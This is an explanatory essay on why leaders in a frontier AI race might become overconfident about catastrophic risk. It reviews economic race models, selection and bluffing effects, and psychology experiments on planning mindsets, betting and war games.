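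Firms in this model race if they see great value in being first and expect others to race, even if they don't overestimate the safety of their own systems. UChicago Harris suggests that this could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and call for regulation while investing billions in it. Their warnings may be sincere, in which case the investment is poor evidence that they underestimate the danger.

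*Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. It finds that recklessness requires at least two players, but that adding more reduces it. In its model, all the players choose the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless one alone determines which levels can be an equilibrium. If real races work like this, a cautious company with a reckless rival could behave just as the rival does, so its conduct would be a poor guide to what it believes.

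Incentives alone could in principle account for a very large risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, they get there in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months with about a 4 per cent chance. The gap arises because the laboratories compete for a prize and because each bears only part of the hazard it creates. Removing the competition first would close more than nine-tenths of the gap. Competition accounts for less if the other cause is removed first, and its average share over the two orders is 65 per cent.

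The 18 months and the 75 per cent are illustrative assumptions, and the strength of the contest is set at whatever value makes the laboratories race at the assumed speed. This method could hide overconfidence. Laboratories would also hurry if they underestimated how much safety they could gain from another month, but in this kind of calculation, their hurry would count as an effect of the contest.

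### When danger restrains competitors

The risk of catastrophe does deter competitors in some models, especially if they can watch and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026) point out that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, like the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues', make their decisions once and for all. Fudenberg and Koh instead model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

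The firms race if the hazard is low. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leading firm pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. A firm that pauses can rely partly on its rival's own wish to avoid disaster, whereas Tan's competitors assume the rival will go ahead anyway.

At intermediate levels of hazard, both racing and restraint are equilibria. Two firms could race while two others with the same technology, profits and knowledge of the danger held back, because each firm does what it expects the other to do. An observer might wrongly conclude that the racing pair thought the technology was safer than the other pair did.

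Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. In one version of the model, a firm sees its rival's new capabilities only after a delay, so a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before the other responds. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar effect when firms decide when to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both are known to be rational, there is a limit to how far they will go. If they see it only after a delay, they can pass that limit, because each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

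Sharing the technology itself could have the opposite effect from knowing how far ahead a rival is. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, laboratories that all publish their findings immediately slow to the pace of the common rule, because none of them can get ahead. Real laboratories publish late and keep some research private, so the effect is probably weaker in practice.

### The most optimistic developer moves first

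The competitors in these models judge the danger correctly, but real developers have to estimate it, and even honest estimates will sometimes be too low. The first developer to deploy can therefore look overconfident even though the race hasn't changed anyone's mind.

Suppose ten developers could each deploy a system with a 50 per cent risk of disaster, and each estimates the risk separately. Their estimates are unbiased and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points, so about two-thirds fall between 35 and 65 per cent. The lowest of the ten will average about 27 per cent. If the most optimistic developer moves first, it will typically have underestimated the risk by 23 points.

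In the earlier example, when the rival had an even chance of arriving first, deploying was the better choice at any risk below 44 per cent. If all ten developers use that threshold, each has about a 34 per cent chance of estimating the risk to be below it and deploying. The chance that at least one of them does so is over 98 per cent.

When more developers join a race, selection can look like rising confidence. The lowest estimate of the risk averages about 42 per cent with two developers and about 27 per cent with ten. The boldest company may be a different one after the others join, so someone who followed only the boldest would see the estimate fall and might conclude that competition breeds overconfidence, even if no company had changed its estimate. The same problem arises in experiments on market entry, where the people who choose to compete may have been optimists to begin with.

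Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. When several oil companies bid for a field of uncertain size, the one that most overestimates the oil is likely to win and pay too much. A sensible bidder therefore bids less than its own estimate suggests. Similarly, a developer that alone thinks a system is safe enough to deploy should ask why the others disagree, though their silence is weak evidence of disagreement if they have no system ready.

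The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning people could each, acting alone, take an action that affects everyone. The most optimistic of them then decides whether it happens, so harmful actions happen too often. An overoptimistic bidder in an auction loses its own money and can learn to bid less next time, but a developer that causes a catastrophe harms everyone and may leave nobody alive to learn from the mistake.

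Pooling the estimates would help a great deal. The average of the ten developers' estimates would fall below 44 per cent only about one time in ten. But rivals have reasons to keep their estimates secret, and a developer might exaggerate the danger to slow the others down. Pooling also helps less if developers rely on the same tests and so make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, averaging the estimates would leave most of the error in place, although the first mover's estimate, the lowest of the ten, would also be less extreme, at about 38 per cent on average instead of 27.

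### Why overconfidence might persist

In 2011, Dominic Johnson and the political scientist James Fowler published an evolutionary model in which overconfident individuals often do at least as well as those with better judgement. Two individuals can each claim a resource. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, both are harmed, and the stronger takes the resource. Neither can tell for certain who is stronger. Overconfidence can spread if the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from fighting.

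For example, suppose you face an opponent who seems slightly stronger. An unbiased person would back down and get nothing. An overconfident one claims the prize. Suppose the opponent backs down half the time, and you win 40 per cent of the fights that follow when it doesn't. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 40, claiming is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 100 − 40) = 50

The overconfident person does better by overrating herself. If the harm from a fight is 200 instead, claiming is worth −30, so backing down is better. In this made-up case, claiming is better if the prize is more than about 0.7 times the harm.

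*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) reports a similar advantage in an agent-based model, a simulation in which many artificial states follow simple rules and compete. Overconfident states came to outnumber unbiased and underconfident ones. They attempted more conquests and so gathered more resources, and they more often joined in attacks on a weak state, which then had to split its defences. When the rules required overwhelming superiority before attacking, overconfident states also fought wars that they were likely to win but that more cautious states avoided.

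In both models, a failure harms only the loser. The outcome is less obvious when one failure can destroy everyone. Suppose a bold company gains on a cautious one in every round of a race but adds a 5 per cent chance per round of a catastrophe that would destroy both. After 20 rounds, there is a 36 per cent chance that both still exist, and if they do, the bold company is ahead. Caution gives the cautious company no advantage over its rival, because any catastrophe destroys them both.

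If a catastrophe would harm everyone, overconfidence no longer benefits the group, but it may still give a developer an advantage over its competitors. Selection could then fill the race with overconfident developers until the disaster, and their disaster-free record would look like evidence of good judgement. Worlds with cautious developers would tend to outlast the others, but selection cannot act on that difference when there is only one world. Smaller failures that ruin the company responsible would still eliminate reckless developers.

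Neither model is strong evidence about modern companies. Johnson and colleagues suggest that selection, learning or an evolved psychology may have entrenched overconfidence even if it no longer brings any benefit. Investors could similarly entrench it by giving more money to founders who promise more. These processes would explain why leaders are overconfident in general, but not why a leader would become more confident when a rival gets close, unless that tendency itself evolved.

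### Showing confidence for effect

Johnson and colleagues note that biologists have proposed bluffing opponents as one advantage of overconfidence. A leader who isn't overconfident can also get this advantage by pretending to be.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team can take more precautions if its lead is larger. At an enmity of 1, a team with an actual lead of 0.3 can sustain a safety level of only 0.3. If it persuades the second team that the lead is 0.6, it can double its safety without being challenged. A bluff could make the race safer, just as a competitor may give up when it learns that it is far behind.

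But a bluff can also push the rival to take more risk. Suppose a company claims that its system is nearly ready, and its rival has the same values as in the example of early deployment. If the claim raises the rival's estimate of the company's chance of arriving first from 10 per cent to 50 per cent, the rival will accept a 44 per cent risk of disaster instead of 10.4 per cent. Whether the rival gives up or takes the greater risk probably depends on whether it thinks it can still win.

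Bluffs about safety are meant for a different audience, such as regulators, customers and a company's own staff. A director might tell them that the risk of an accident is 2 per cent when she privately puts it at 30 per cent. Listeners who know that she gains from sounding sure should give her words little weight, but they could learn more from choices that would cost her money if she were lying. Suppose an insurer offers to cover 1 billion dollars of liability for an accident. If she believes the risk is 2 per cent, her expected liability is 20 million dollars, and she should refuse to pay much more than that for cover. If she believes it is 30 per cent, her expected liability is 300 million, and cover at 100 million is well worth buying.

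This test works only for accidents that a company could survive and would have to pay for. A company can ignore any damages beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. Tan makes a similar point about catastrophes that kill everyone, because nobody would be left to pay.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about what happens to a leader's private estimate of the risk from her own system when she learns that a rival is close:

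| Explanation | Her private estimate of the risk | What else one should find |
|---|---|---|
| Change of belief | Falls without new evidence about the system | Her public estimate falls too |
| Rational risk-taking | Stays the same, or rises if she cuts precautions | She accepts a higher risk than before |
| Selection | Stays the same | The first to deploy were already the most optimistic |
| Bluffing | Stays the same | Her public estimate falls, and varies with the audience |

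It would help to record both the risk a decision-maker expects and the highest risk she would accept. If minutes show only that a board approved a launch, readers can't tell whether the board lowered its estimate of the risk from 50 per cent to 30 or raised its limit from 10 per cent to 60. An unchanged estimate also needs checking against the decision-maker's precautions, since she may have cut them.

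However, a fall in the estimate isn't always due to bias. If the rival has safely deployed a similar system, she has good reason to think her own is safer. A fair test would use news about how close the rival is that gives no information about whether the technology works, such as a report that the rival has hired more engineers or bought more computers. If her confidence in winning rose after such news, that would be a clearer sign that something other than evidence had changed her mind.

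Detecting selection requires risk estimates from developers that held back as well as from those that went ahead. If the ones that went ahead were just as bold before any rival appeared, the race didn't cause their boldness. If risk estimates fell across the whole group, selection can't be the full explanation.

A leader who overestimates her rival will look like a rational risk-taker on all these measures, because her view of her own system hasn't changed. Researchers could catch her mistake by comparing her estimate of the rival with the intelligence she had, or by seeing what she does when better intelligence arrives. If her estimate of her own system is sound, news that the rival is years behind should make her wait.

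Bluffing is hard to distinguish from the effect of an implemental mindset if the leader comes to believe her own claims, because her private estimate of the risk then falls along with her public one. The order of events may still help to tell them apart. If she was making confident speeches for months before her private estimate fell, she probably talked herself into the lower estimate.

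## Laboratory experiments on planning and confidence

Long before anyone described an implemental mindset, psychologists had found signs that people become more confident once they commit themselves. In 1968 Robert Knox and James Inkster asked people at a racetrack to rate their horse's chance of winning. Some were about to bet and others had just done so. Those who had just bet were more optimistic, although betting had not changed the horse's chances.

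### Before and after a bet

Knox and Inkster's result is consistent with cognitive dissonance, but it could also reflect a selection effect, because they interviewed different people before and after betting. Anyone who lost confidence in the queue could leave without betting, so those interviewed afterwards would be the more confident ones. Bettors may also learn something useful in the last minute before betting, such as a change in the odds.

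Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977), in *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*, repeated the comparison with visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition who were about to play a game of chance or had just agreed to play one. The results strongly supported Knox and Inkster. Players can't learn anything useful about a game of chance at the last minute, so new information probably doesn't explain the difference. But it could still have arisen because reluctant players walked away before agreeing to play.

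Brownstein (2003), in *The Effects of Coherence-Based Reasoning on Betting Decisions*, avoided this problem by having the same people rate horses before and after betting. He later published the work with Stephen Read and Dan Simon. Ninety online volunteers read charts about four racehorses and rated each horse's chance of winning from 1 to 15. He then offered them a bet on a second race, with extra tickets in a $200 lottery if their horse won. The second race had the same four horses under new names and in a new order, so the evidence about them hadn't changed. The volunteers rated them twice, placed their bets and rated them once more.

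Ratings of the chosen horse rose after the bet, as dissonance theory predicts. But they had also been rising before it, while ratings of the other three horses hardly changed. Brownstein thinks that people try to make their beliefs fit together. If a horse's past wins impress a bettor, its other strengths begin to seem more important and its rivals' strengths less so, which makes the horse seem better still. This continues as long as she thinks about the race.

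In the Rubicon model, by contrast, people weigh their options impartially until they decide. If Brownstein is right, a leader's confidence could rise for weeks while she is sincerely still making up her mind, and it would not change sharply when she decided.

Some of the rise before the bet could occur without any bias, though. Suppose two bettors each start by rating horses A and B at 8, and their ratings shift at random as they reread the charts. One ends up rating A at 9 and B at 7 and bets on A, while the other ends up with the reverse and bets on B. Neither was biased, but each bet on a horse whose rating had risen. Random shifts should also lower the ratings of the rejected horses. Brownstein found no clear fall before the bet, but a small one would be hard to detect when it is spread across three horses.

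It is also hard to tell how much of the later rise came after the decision. In the largest of Brownstein's three experiments, some of the 411 volunteers didn't know that he would ask them to bet. The share of this group who gave their top rating to the horse they chose rose from 43 per cent just before he asked to 76 per cent just after they bet. Many presumably changed their minds when they looked at the charts again to place the bet, so the rise includes changes that led to the choice as well as any that followed from it.

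Brownstein also expected people to favour their horse more strongly when more was at stake. In the same experiment, people who stood to win something rated their chosen horse higher than those who didn't know they would bet. But the difference was already there at the first rating, when everyone had the same instructions. The groups may have differed for another reason, perhaps because people could drop out after reading what the second part involved.

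### Two exercises in thinking

A bettor chooses a horse, risks money on it and starts hoping it will win at almost the same time, so researchers at a racetrack can't tell which of these made her more confident. Studies of mindsets avoid this problem because a mindset carries over to unrelated tasks, unlike a task set, Gollwitzer and Keller's term for deliberately adjusting one's thinking to the task at hand. For example, if planning a house move makes someone feel safer from illness, the plan can't have given her a reason to feel that way.

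Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995), in *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions*, used two written exercises to put students in a deliberative or an implemental mindset. For the deliberative mindset, students named an unresolved personal problem, such as whether to go to graduate school or end a relationship. They listed the good and bad consequences of making a change and of leaving things alone, said how certain each consequence was, and noted the difficulties a change might bring. For the implemental mindset, students named a project they had already decided on and could complete within three months. They listed its five most important steps and wrote down when, where and how they would take each one. The exercises took 30 to 40 minutes.

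These exercises differ in more than whether the person has decided. One makes people dwell on an unsolved problem and what could go wrong, while the other leaves them with a clear plan. The students who deliberated ended up in a much worse mood. If they then rated their prospects lower, their mood might be the cause, so it matters whether the results hold after adjusting for mood.

### Control over a light

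Peter Gollwitzer and R. F. Kinney used these exercises in 1989 to study the illusion of control. In *Why We Thought That Action Mind-Sets Affect Illusions of Control*, Gollwitzer (2003) explains that they expected people to be prone to the illusion when they were planning but not when they were pondering a decision.

After the exercise, participants tried to make a light come on by pressing a button or leaving it alone. Their choice had no effect on the light, which came on 75 per cent of the time for some participants and 25 per cent for others. When the light came on often, people who had been planning thought they were controlling it, while people who had been deliberating did not. A group that had done neither exercise felt significantly more control than the deliberators and tended to feel less than the planners.

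Of the experiments on mindsets, this one gives the clearest evidence of overconfidence, because the participants had no control over the light and any belief that they did was wrong. It also suggests that planning alone isn't enough to produce a strong illusion of control, since the illusion was weaker in planners whose light seldom came on. They seem to have needed a run of good results to take credit for.

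Taylor and Gollwitzer point out, however, that a light and a button are unfamiliar and artificial. An exercise might easily change people's beliefs about a strange machine without affecting beliefs based on years of experience.

### Perceived risk and self-ratings

To test more familiar beliefs, Taylor and Gollwitzer asked 81 college students, after an exercise in either planning or deliberating, about five misfortunes that included divorce and a car accident. The students rated from 1 to 7 how likely each was to happen to them and to the average student of their sex. Subtracting the ratings for themselves from those for the average student shows how much safer than average they felt, with zero meaning no safer. Planners averaged 9.71 and deliberators 6.00. Another 22 students who had done no exercise averaged 6.05, so planning seems to have made people feel safer, while deliberating made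 no difference.

Self-esteem showed the reverse pattern, with deliberators scoring lower than the other two groups, which were about equal. Scores on a general measure of optimism about life didn't differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because such optimism is a stable trait or because the students completed this measure last, when the effect of the exercise may have been fading.

A second study, with 70 participants and 31 others who did no exercise, varied the order of the questions and found no sign of fading. This time participants compared themselves with the average student on 21 qualities, such as academic ability and cheerfulness, and a score of 84 meant average. Planners scored 112, people who had done no exercise 103, and deliberators 96. Planners also felt less vulnerable than the other groups to all the misfortunes in the study, especially those that people think they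 can control, such as developing a drinking problem.

Low mood doesn't seem to explain these results. After adjustment for mood, the planners still felt safer than the deliberators in both studies and rated themselves higher on the 21 qualities, but the difference in self-esteem shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

The comparison with students who did neither exercise is less reliable. Taylor and Gollwitzer tested those students together in a classroom to save time, a decision they later called a "false economy". They tested the planners and deliberators one at a time in a quiet place, so the comparison between those two groups doesn't have this problem.

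All these scores measure overplacement, since the students were comparing themselves with others. A planner's score would rise equally whether she thought that others were in more danger or that she was in less, so her score could rise while her estimate of her own risk stayed the same. In a technology race, she resembles a director who comes to think that her company is less accident-prone than its competitors. By Tan's formula, that belief would add to the reward she sees in going first.

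### Thoughts for and against a goal

In their third study, Taylor and Gollwitzer looked at what people think about when they are not told to list advantages and disadvantages. Eighty male students in Munich each thought about a personal matter in their own way, for as long as they liked, and then wrote down their thoughts. Some were undecided about the matter, some had settled on a project but not begun it, and the rest had already begun. The researchers asked the last two groups to consider whether they had made the right choice.

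| Average number of thoughts | Undecided | Decided, not begun | Begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good consequences | 1.65 | 1.20 | 0.62 |
| Bad consequences | 1.85 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| When, where and how to act | 0.38 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Matters unrelated to the goal | 0.65 | 1.04 | 1.72 |

The students who had decided thought of about five good consequences for every bad one, even though they had been asked to question their choice. They did this before they had begun to act on it, as the Rubicon model predicts. Their minds also wandered more, perhaps because they found the question tiresome.

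Part of the difference may arise without bias, because people tend to adopt projects that have more advantages than disadvantages and stay undecided about the rest. Even an impartial person would therefore have more good things to say about a project she had chosen. The study can't separate this effect from bias because each student picked his own project.

Few students in any group thought about whether they would succeed. These thoughts made up 6 per cent of the total, and the undecided students averaged 0.31 such thoughts each. A leader could therefore weigh the merits of a launch at length, and quite fairly, without asking how likely it is to go wrong.

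### Expected success and performance

Other experiments asked people how well they expected to do at a task, which is closer to confidence in winning. *Mindsets Affect Risk Perception and Risk-Taking Behavior* (Keller and Gollwitzer, 2017) cites Puca (2001) as evidence that people give more optimistic estimates of success while planning than while deliberating.

Armor and Taylor (2003), in *The Effects of Mindset on Behavior*, made the exercise more like a real decision by having deliberators weigh the merits of taking part in a task they were about to do, instead of an unrelated personal problem. The planners expected to do better than the deliberators and did perform better, so the gap in expectations doesn't by itself show that the planners were more overconfident.

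### A closer test with a smaller effect

Keller and Gollwitzer repeated the second of the 1995 studies with 114 high school students, with an average age of 17. They also corrected the flaw in the original comparison group by having the new group take part in the same setting as everyone else. Students in this group searched for the letter "m" in a Czech text, which few German students can read.

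The scores below show how much safer than average people felt. In the last four rows, each score covers four misfortunes.

| Study and type of misfortune | Deliberating | Neither | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Gollwitzer, five of mixed type | 6.00 | 6.05 | 9.71 |
| Taylor and Gollwitzer, controllable | 3.41 | 3.10 | 8.26 |
| Taylor and Gollwitzer, uncontrollable | 2.35 | 2.97 | 5.03 |
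| Keller and Gollwitzer, controllable | 5.60 | 6.21 | 7.69 |
| Keller and Gollwitzer, uncontrollable | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.44 |

For controllable misfortunes, the gap between planners and deliberators shrank from 4.85 points in the earlier study to 2.09 in Keller and Gollwitzer's, or about half a point per misfortune on a seven-point scale. For uncontrollable ones, the gap nearly disappeared. The two studies used partly different misfortunes, and Keller and Gollwitzer suspect that some of theirs, such as a terrorist attack, were too extreme for any exercise to matter.

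The gap of 2.09 points is about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's scores vary. If you picked one planner and one deliberator at random, the planner would feel safer about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the exercises had no effect. Keller and Gollwitzer had expected a larger effect, about 0.7 standard deviations, and chose their sample size to detect it. If the true effect is half a standard deviation, a study of that size would find a significant difference little more than half the time.

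Their statistical evidence was also mixed. Results usually count as significant if chance alone would produce them less than one time in twenty. The direct comparison of planners and deliberators on controllable misfortunes passed this test, but the comparison of all three groups narrowly failed it, as did the combined score for all eight misfortunes. Adjusting for bad mood strengthened most of the results. Taylor and Gollwitzer's earlier work gave a reason to make this adjustment, but analysing the data in two ways also makes a significant result more likely to arise by chance.

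It is therefore fairly likely that planning makes people feel safer from risks they think they can control, but the effect is probably smaller than the 1995 results suggest. The samples were small. Gollwitzer also took part in all three studies, including the one with the light, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate laboratories had run them.

### Taking risks

A person may feel safer without taking more risks. Keller and Gollwitzer cite a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) of attempts to change how people see a risk. Attempts that raised perceived risk by 0.75 standard deviations changed behaviour by only 0.25 standard deviations. If mindsets worked in the same proportion, an effect of 0.5 standard deviations on perceived risk would change behaviour by about 0.17.

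Keller and Gollwitzer tested behaviour directly with 75 university students, who did one of the exercises or a neutral task and then pumped up 20 balloons on a computer. Each pump added 5 cents to a balloon's value. Students could bank the money at any time but lost it if the balloon burst, which could happen after anything from 2 to 116 pumps. On the balloons they banked, planners averaged 46 pumps and deliberators 38. Planners also burst more balloons, 9.0 compared with 7.4.

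The difference in pumps is about 0.7 standard deviations, four times the size expected from the meta-analysis. Mindsets may affect behaviour through something other than perceived risk. The result may also be partly luck, since the comparison involved only 50 people, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size.

The neutral group behaved almost exactly like the planners, with 46 pumps and 9.0 burst balloons. So deliberating seems to have made people cautious in this experiment, whereas in the studies of perceived risk, planning seemed to make them feel safe. This matters for the Rubicon theory because, if people are normally as bold as planners, a leader who was never deliberating won't become any bolder when she starts to plan.

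The planners' extra risk was also worth taking. If the bursting points were spread evenly over the range, stopping at 38 pumps would earn about 1.31 euros per balloon on average, and stopping at 46 would earn about 1.42. The best policy, stopping at 58 or 59, would earn about 1.49. The planners were closer to it, so they were less overcautious, and the experiment does not show that they were overconfident.

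Other studies of risk-taking have produced conflicting results. Keller and Gollwitzer describe a 2014 study by Hügelschäfer and Achtziger in which women took more risk with imaginary financial gambles after planning than after deliberating, and men took less. In 2016 Rahn, Jaudas and Achtziger found that risk-taking did not differ between the mindsets. People know the odds in these gambles but have to guess them in the balloon task, and Keller and Gollwitzer suggest that planners may have an advantage at guessing.

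The effect may also depend on how much risk a person already likes to take. About two weeks before the balloon task, the students could stake up to one euro on a fifty-fifty chance of tripling it. Students who staked more went on to burst more balloons, but the link was clear only among the planners. The difference between planners and deliberators fell just short of significance, so it may be chance. If it is real, planning may let bold people act on their taste for risk and have less effect on cautious people. The effect would then be stronger in companies that put bold people in charge.

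### Decisions that people have already made

In the exercises, people think about one matter and later make a judgement about an unrelated one. A leader usually judges the thing she has decided on, and the evidence from cases like that is less favourable to the theory.

In 1999 Weinstein and Lyon studied people who were considering whether to test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas. Those who had decided to test felt more at risk than those who were undecided, even after watching a video with new information about radon. This is the opposite of what the idea of an implemental mindset implies.

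Keller and Gollwitzer object that having decided isn't the same as having planned, and that Weinstein and Lyon should have asked about unrelated risks. This is a fair defence of the laboratory results, but it makes them harder to apply to leaders. In a race, how a director judges the system she has decided to launch matters much more than her opinion of unrelated risks. The radon study isn't a good guide to that judgment either, because people test for radon when they are worried about it, and deciding to take a precaution could easily have the opposite effect from deciding to run a risk.

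The effect of deliberation also depends on commitment. Gagné and Lydon found in 2001 that the effect of mindset on people's illusions about their romantic relationships depended on how committed they were and whether they had been thinking about the relationship itself. In the experiment mentioned earlier, weighing a settled goal again made people more committed to it, and this commitment also affected their behaviour. According to Keller and Gollwitzer, people who reconsidered a goal they had already adopted were three and a half times as likely to visit a website about it as people who deliberated before deciding. They suggest that someone who reconsiders a risky habit might likewise come to think it safer, though they didn't test this.

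### From students to leaders

Most participants were students, and their goals were getting a degree or losing weight. They spent about half an hour on an exercise and answered questions a few minutes later. They faced no rival, and a mistake would have cost them at most a few euros. The experiments bear only on whether an implemental mindset raises confidence. They don't test whether believing that a contest is near produces that mindset, because nobody told the participants that one was near.

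Some differences between students and leaders could make the effect stronger in leaders. Taylor and Gollwitzer report that their exercises worked less well in pilot studies with first- and second-year students, apparently because few of them were making important decisions. Their final-year students, by contrast, were choosing careers and partners. A director planning the launch of her company's most important product may be more absorbed than either group, and may stay so for months instead of half an hour.

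Other differences suggest the opposite. The exercises did not significantly change students' general optimism about life, and an expert's opinion of a technology may be just as hard to change. The experiments also give each person only one exercise, whereas a director plans some matters and weighs others on the same day. They therefore don't show which state of mind she would be in when she read a safety report.

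Even a modest effect could matter when a decision is close. Suppose leaders' estimates of a risk vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier example of ten developers, and planning lowers each estimate by half a standard deviation, or 7.5 points. A leader who would have put the risk of disaster at 50 per cent now puts it at 42.5. With a rival who has an even chance of arriving first, deploying was the better choice at any risk below 44 per cent, so she deploys when she would otherwise have waited. If her first estimate had been 70 per cent, the same bias would not have changed her decision. The figure of half a standard deviation comes from teenagers' opinions about matters such as drinking problems, so the effect on an expert's estimate could be much smaller or larger.

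In response to doubts about student samples, Johnson and Tierney argue that experts have the same biases, especially under stress. The survey of national security officials gives general support to the claim that experts have these biases, but it didn't compare people who were planning with people who were deliberating.

Brownstein advertised his second and third experiments on a website for racing enthusiasts, and classed people as experts if they had bet on at least 20 races and said they knew quite a lot about racing. The 123 experts in one experiment and 158 in the other rated the horse they chose more highly as they approached the bet, just as novices did. Experience therefore didn't prevent the rise, even though regular bettors soon find out whether they were right.

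Brownstein also concludes that experts favour their chosen horse more than novices do. He bases this on experts' wider gap between the chosen horse and the others over the ratings as a whole. But someone who understands a racing chart should see larger differences between horses, so a wide gap could be a sign of knowledge. The ratings also don't show that anyone was overconfident, because a score of 12 out of 15 isn't a probability that can be compared with the result.

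The evidence on experts supports only half of Johnson and Tierney's reply. Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from overconfidence, but none of these experiments put experts under stress or gave them the planning exercise.

A company could cheaply run the missing experiment, which would test whether planning makes experts overconfident about their own work. Before a routine release, it could ask its engineers for the probability of a serious fault. Half of them, chosen at random, would answer just before a session on planning the launch, and the other half just after it. The session would have to contain no news about the system's safety. If, over many releases, the engineers who answered after the session gave lower probabilities, and faults were at least as common as the other group had expected, planning would have made them overconfident.

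## Experiments on competition, war games and simulated technology races

The students in the mindset experiments planned a project without an opponent. In other experiments people compete, sometimes choosing between a safe move and a dangerous one. Most of these studies recorded only what the players did. A player may gamble because she thinks the odds are good, or she may know they are bad and gamble anyway, so her choice is evidence of overconfidence only if something else shows what she believed.

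### Entering a crowded market

Collins cites a study of American manufacturers in which over 60 per cent of new entrants had left the market within five years and almost 80 per cent within ten. The founders may have been overconfident, or they may have known the odds and thought the possible profits were worth the risk.

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tried to separate these explanations in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). In each round, a group of 12 to 16 people decided privately whether to enter a market with room for a stated number of successful firms, from two to eight. The best-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If a market had room for four, nine entrants would make no money overall, because the five losers would lose $50 in total. Chance decided the ranking in some rounds, while in others it depended on how well people did on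 puzzles or a quiz they would take later.

More people entered in rounds where skill decided the ranking. Payoffs were the same in the other rounds, so a general taste for gambling can't explain the difference. Participants also forecast how many others would enter, so it is unlikely that they had simply underestimated the number of entrants. Many expected the entrants to lose money as a group and entered anyway, as if they thought other people would bear the losses.

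The effect was stronger in groups whose members had volunteered after hearing that skill would matter. Camerer and Lovallo called this mistake reference group neglect. For example, someone who knows more about sport than 90% of people can reasonably expect to win a sports quiz against the general public. If only keen fans sign up, she should expect to finish near the middle, but she may still compare herself with the public.

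This is overplacement, and leaders in a technology race seem likely to make the same mistake. A company that hires some of the best engineers may feel sure of winning, even though its rivals have also hired some of the best. However, reference group neglect comes from paying too little attention to competitors. News that a rival is close should draw attention to that rival and so might reduce this kind of overconfidence, whereas the Rubicon theory predicts that confidence will rise.

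Camerer and Lovallo inferred people's confidence in their own success mostly from their decisions to enter. But some people may prefer to bet on their own skill, even at the same odds. A player who thinks she has a 40 per cent chance either way might enter when a quiz decides the outcome, because she enjoys quizzes, and stay out when a lottery does. Players' forecasts of how many others would enter don't rule this out, because they don't show what chance each player gave herself.

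### When a task looks hard

In another experiment on market entry, in 2007, Moore and colleagues varied how difficult the industry seemed. Collins reports that too many people entered when it looked easy and too few when it looked hard. They thought too much about their own strengths and weaknesses and too little about their competitors', so they forgot that an industry's difficulty affects everyone in it.

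This matches the pattern in quizzes, where people who find the questions hard often rate themselves below others. The reverse happens when a task turns out easier than expected. In Collins's example, someone expects everyone to score 70 per cent on a test, then learns that she scored 90. The test was probably easier than she thought, which would help everyone, but she may also have had a good day. She therefore raises her estimate of other people's scores, but to less than 90, and concludes that she did better than they did.

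Suppose two developers' systems each have a 50 per cent chance of being safe. One developer's director first estimated the chance at 90 per cent for both. Her own project has gone badly, so she lowers its estimate to 70 per cent. She knows less about the rival's difficulties, so she lowers its estimate only to 80 per cent. She now overestimates her own system's safety by 20 percentage points but thinks the rival's system is safer.

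By Tan's formula, that second belief could stop her from hurrying. With a prize of 100 and a catastrophe costing 1,000, the gain from going first, before the cost of deploying, is

0.7 × 100 + 1,000 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −30

She would rather let the rival go first. If she had correctly judged both systems to be 50 per cent safe, the gain would have been 50. If the work had instead gone better than expected, and she had raised her estimate of her own system's safety from 70 to 90 per cent and of the rival's from 70 to 80, the gain would have been 190. The same way of learning from experience can therefore make a developer less willing to go first if she finds safety hard, and more willing if she finds it easy.

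If nobody knows how to make a technology safe, its developers should resemble the director whose work went badly, but only if the problem feels hard to them. A student facing questions about Amazonian plants knows at once that she is struggling, but a developer whose precautions have never been seriously tested may get no such signal, so an unsolved problem can feel easy. Developers may also rate themselves above their rivals at building a system and below them at controlling it, if its abilities keep exceeding their expectations while they clearly still don't know how to make it safe.

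The prediction also depends on leaders knowing less about their rivals' work than about their own. If a rival publishes detailed accounts of its failures, a leader has less reason to think the rival is handling its problems better.

### Expectations and attacks in a war game

In 2006 Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues asked people about their chances before a simulated conflict. According to The Decision Lab, 200 volunteers each led a fictitious country in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds on its border. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon describe the rules in an account reproduced in *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases*. In each of six rounds, players could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. They also divided their country's wealth between the military, infrastructure and cash. They were told they would get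 a bonus for winning, and more than one strategy could win.

Before playing, the players ranked themselves against one another. On the whole, they predicted higher ranks than they could all have achieved, and those who later attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident. *Overconfidence is a disadvantage in war, finds study* (2006), which reposts a *New Scientist* report, adds that the players who expected to do best tended to do worst. Men were more overconfident than women. But within each sex, testosterone levels in saliva did not predict expectations, so the experiment did not support the popular idea that the hormone makes people confident.

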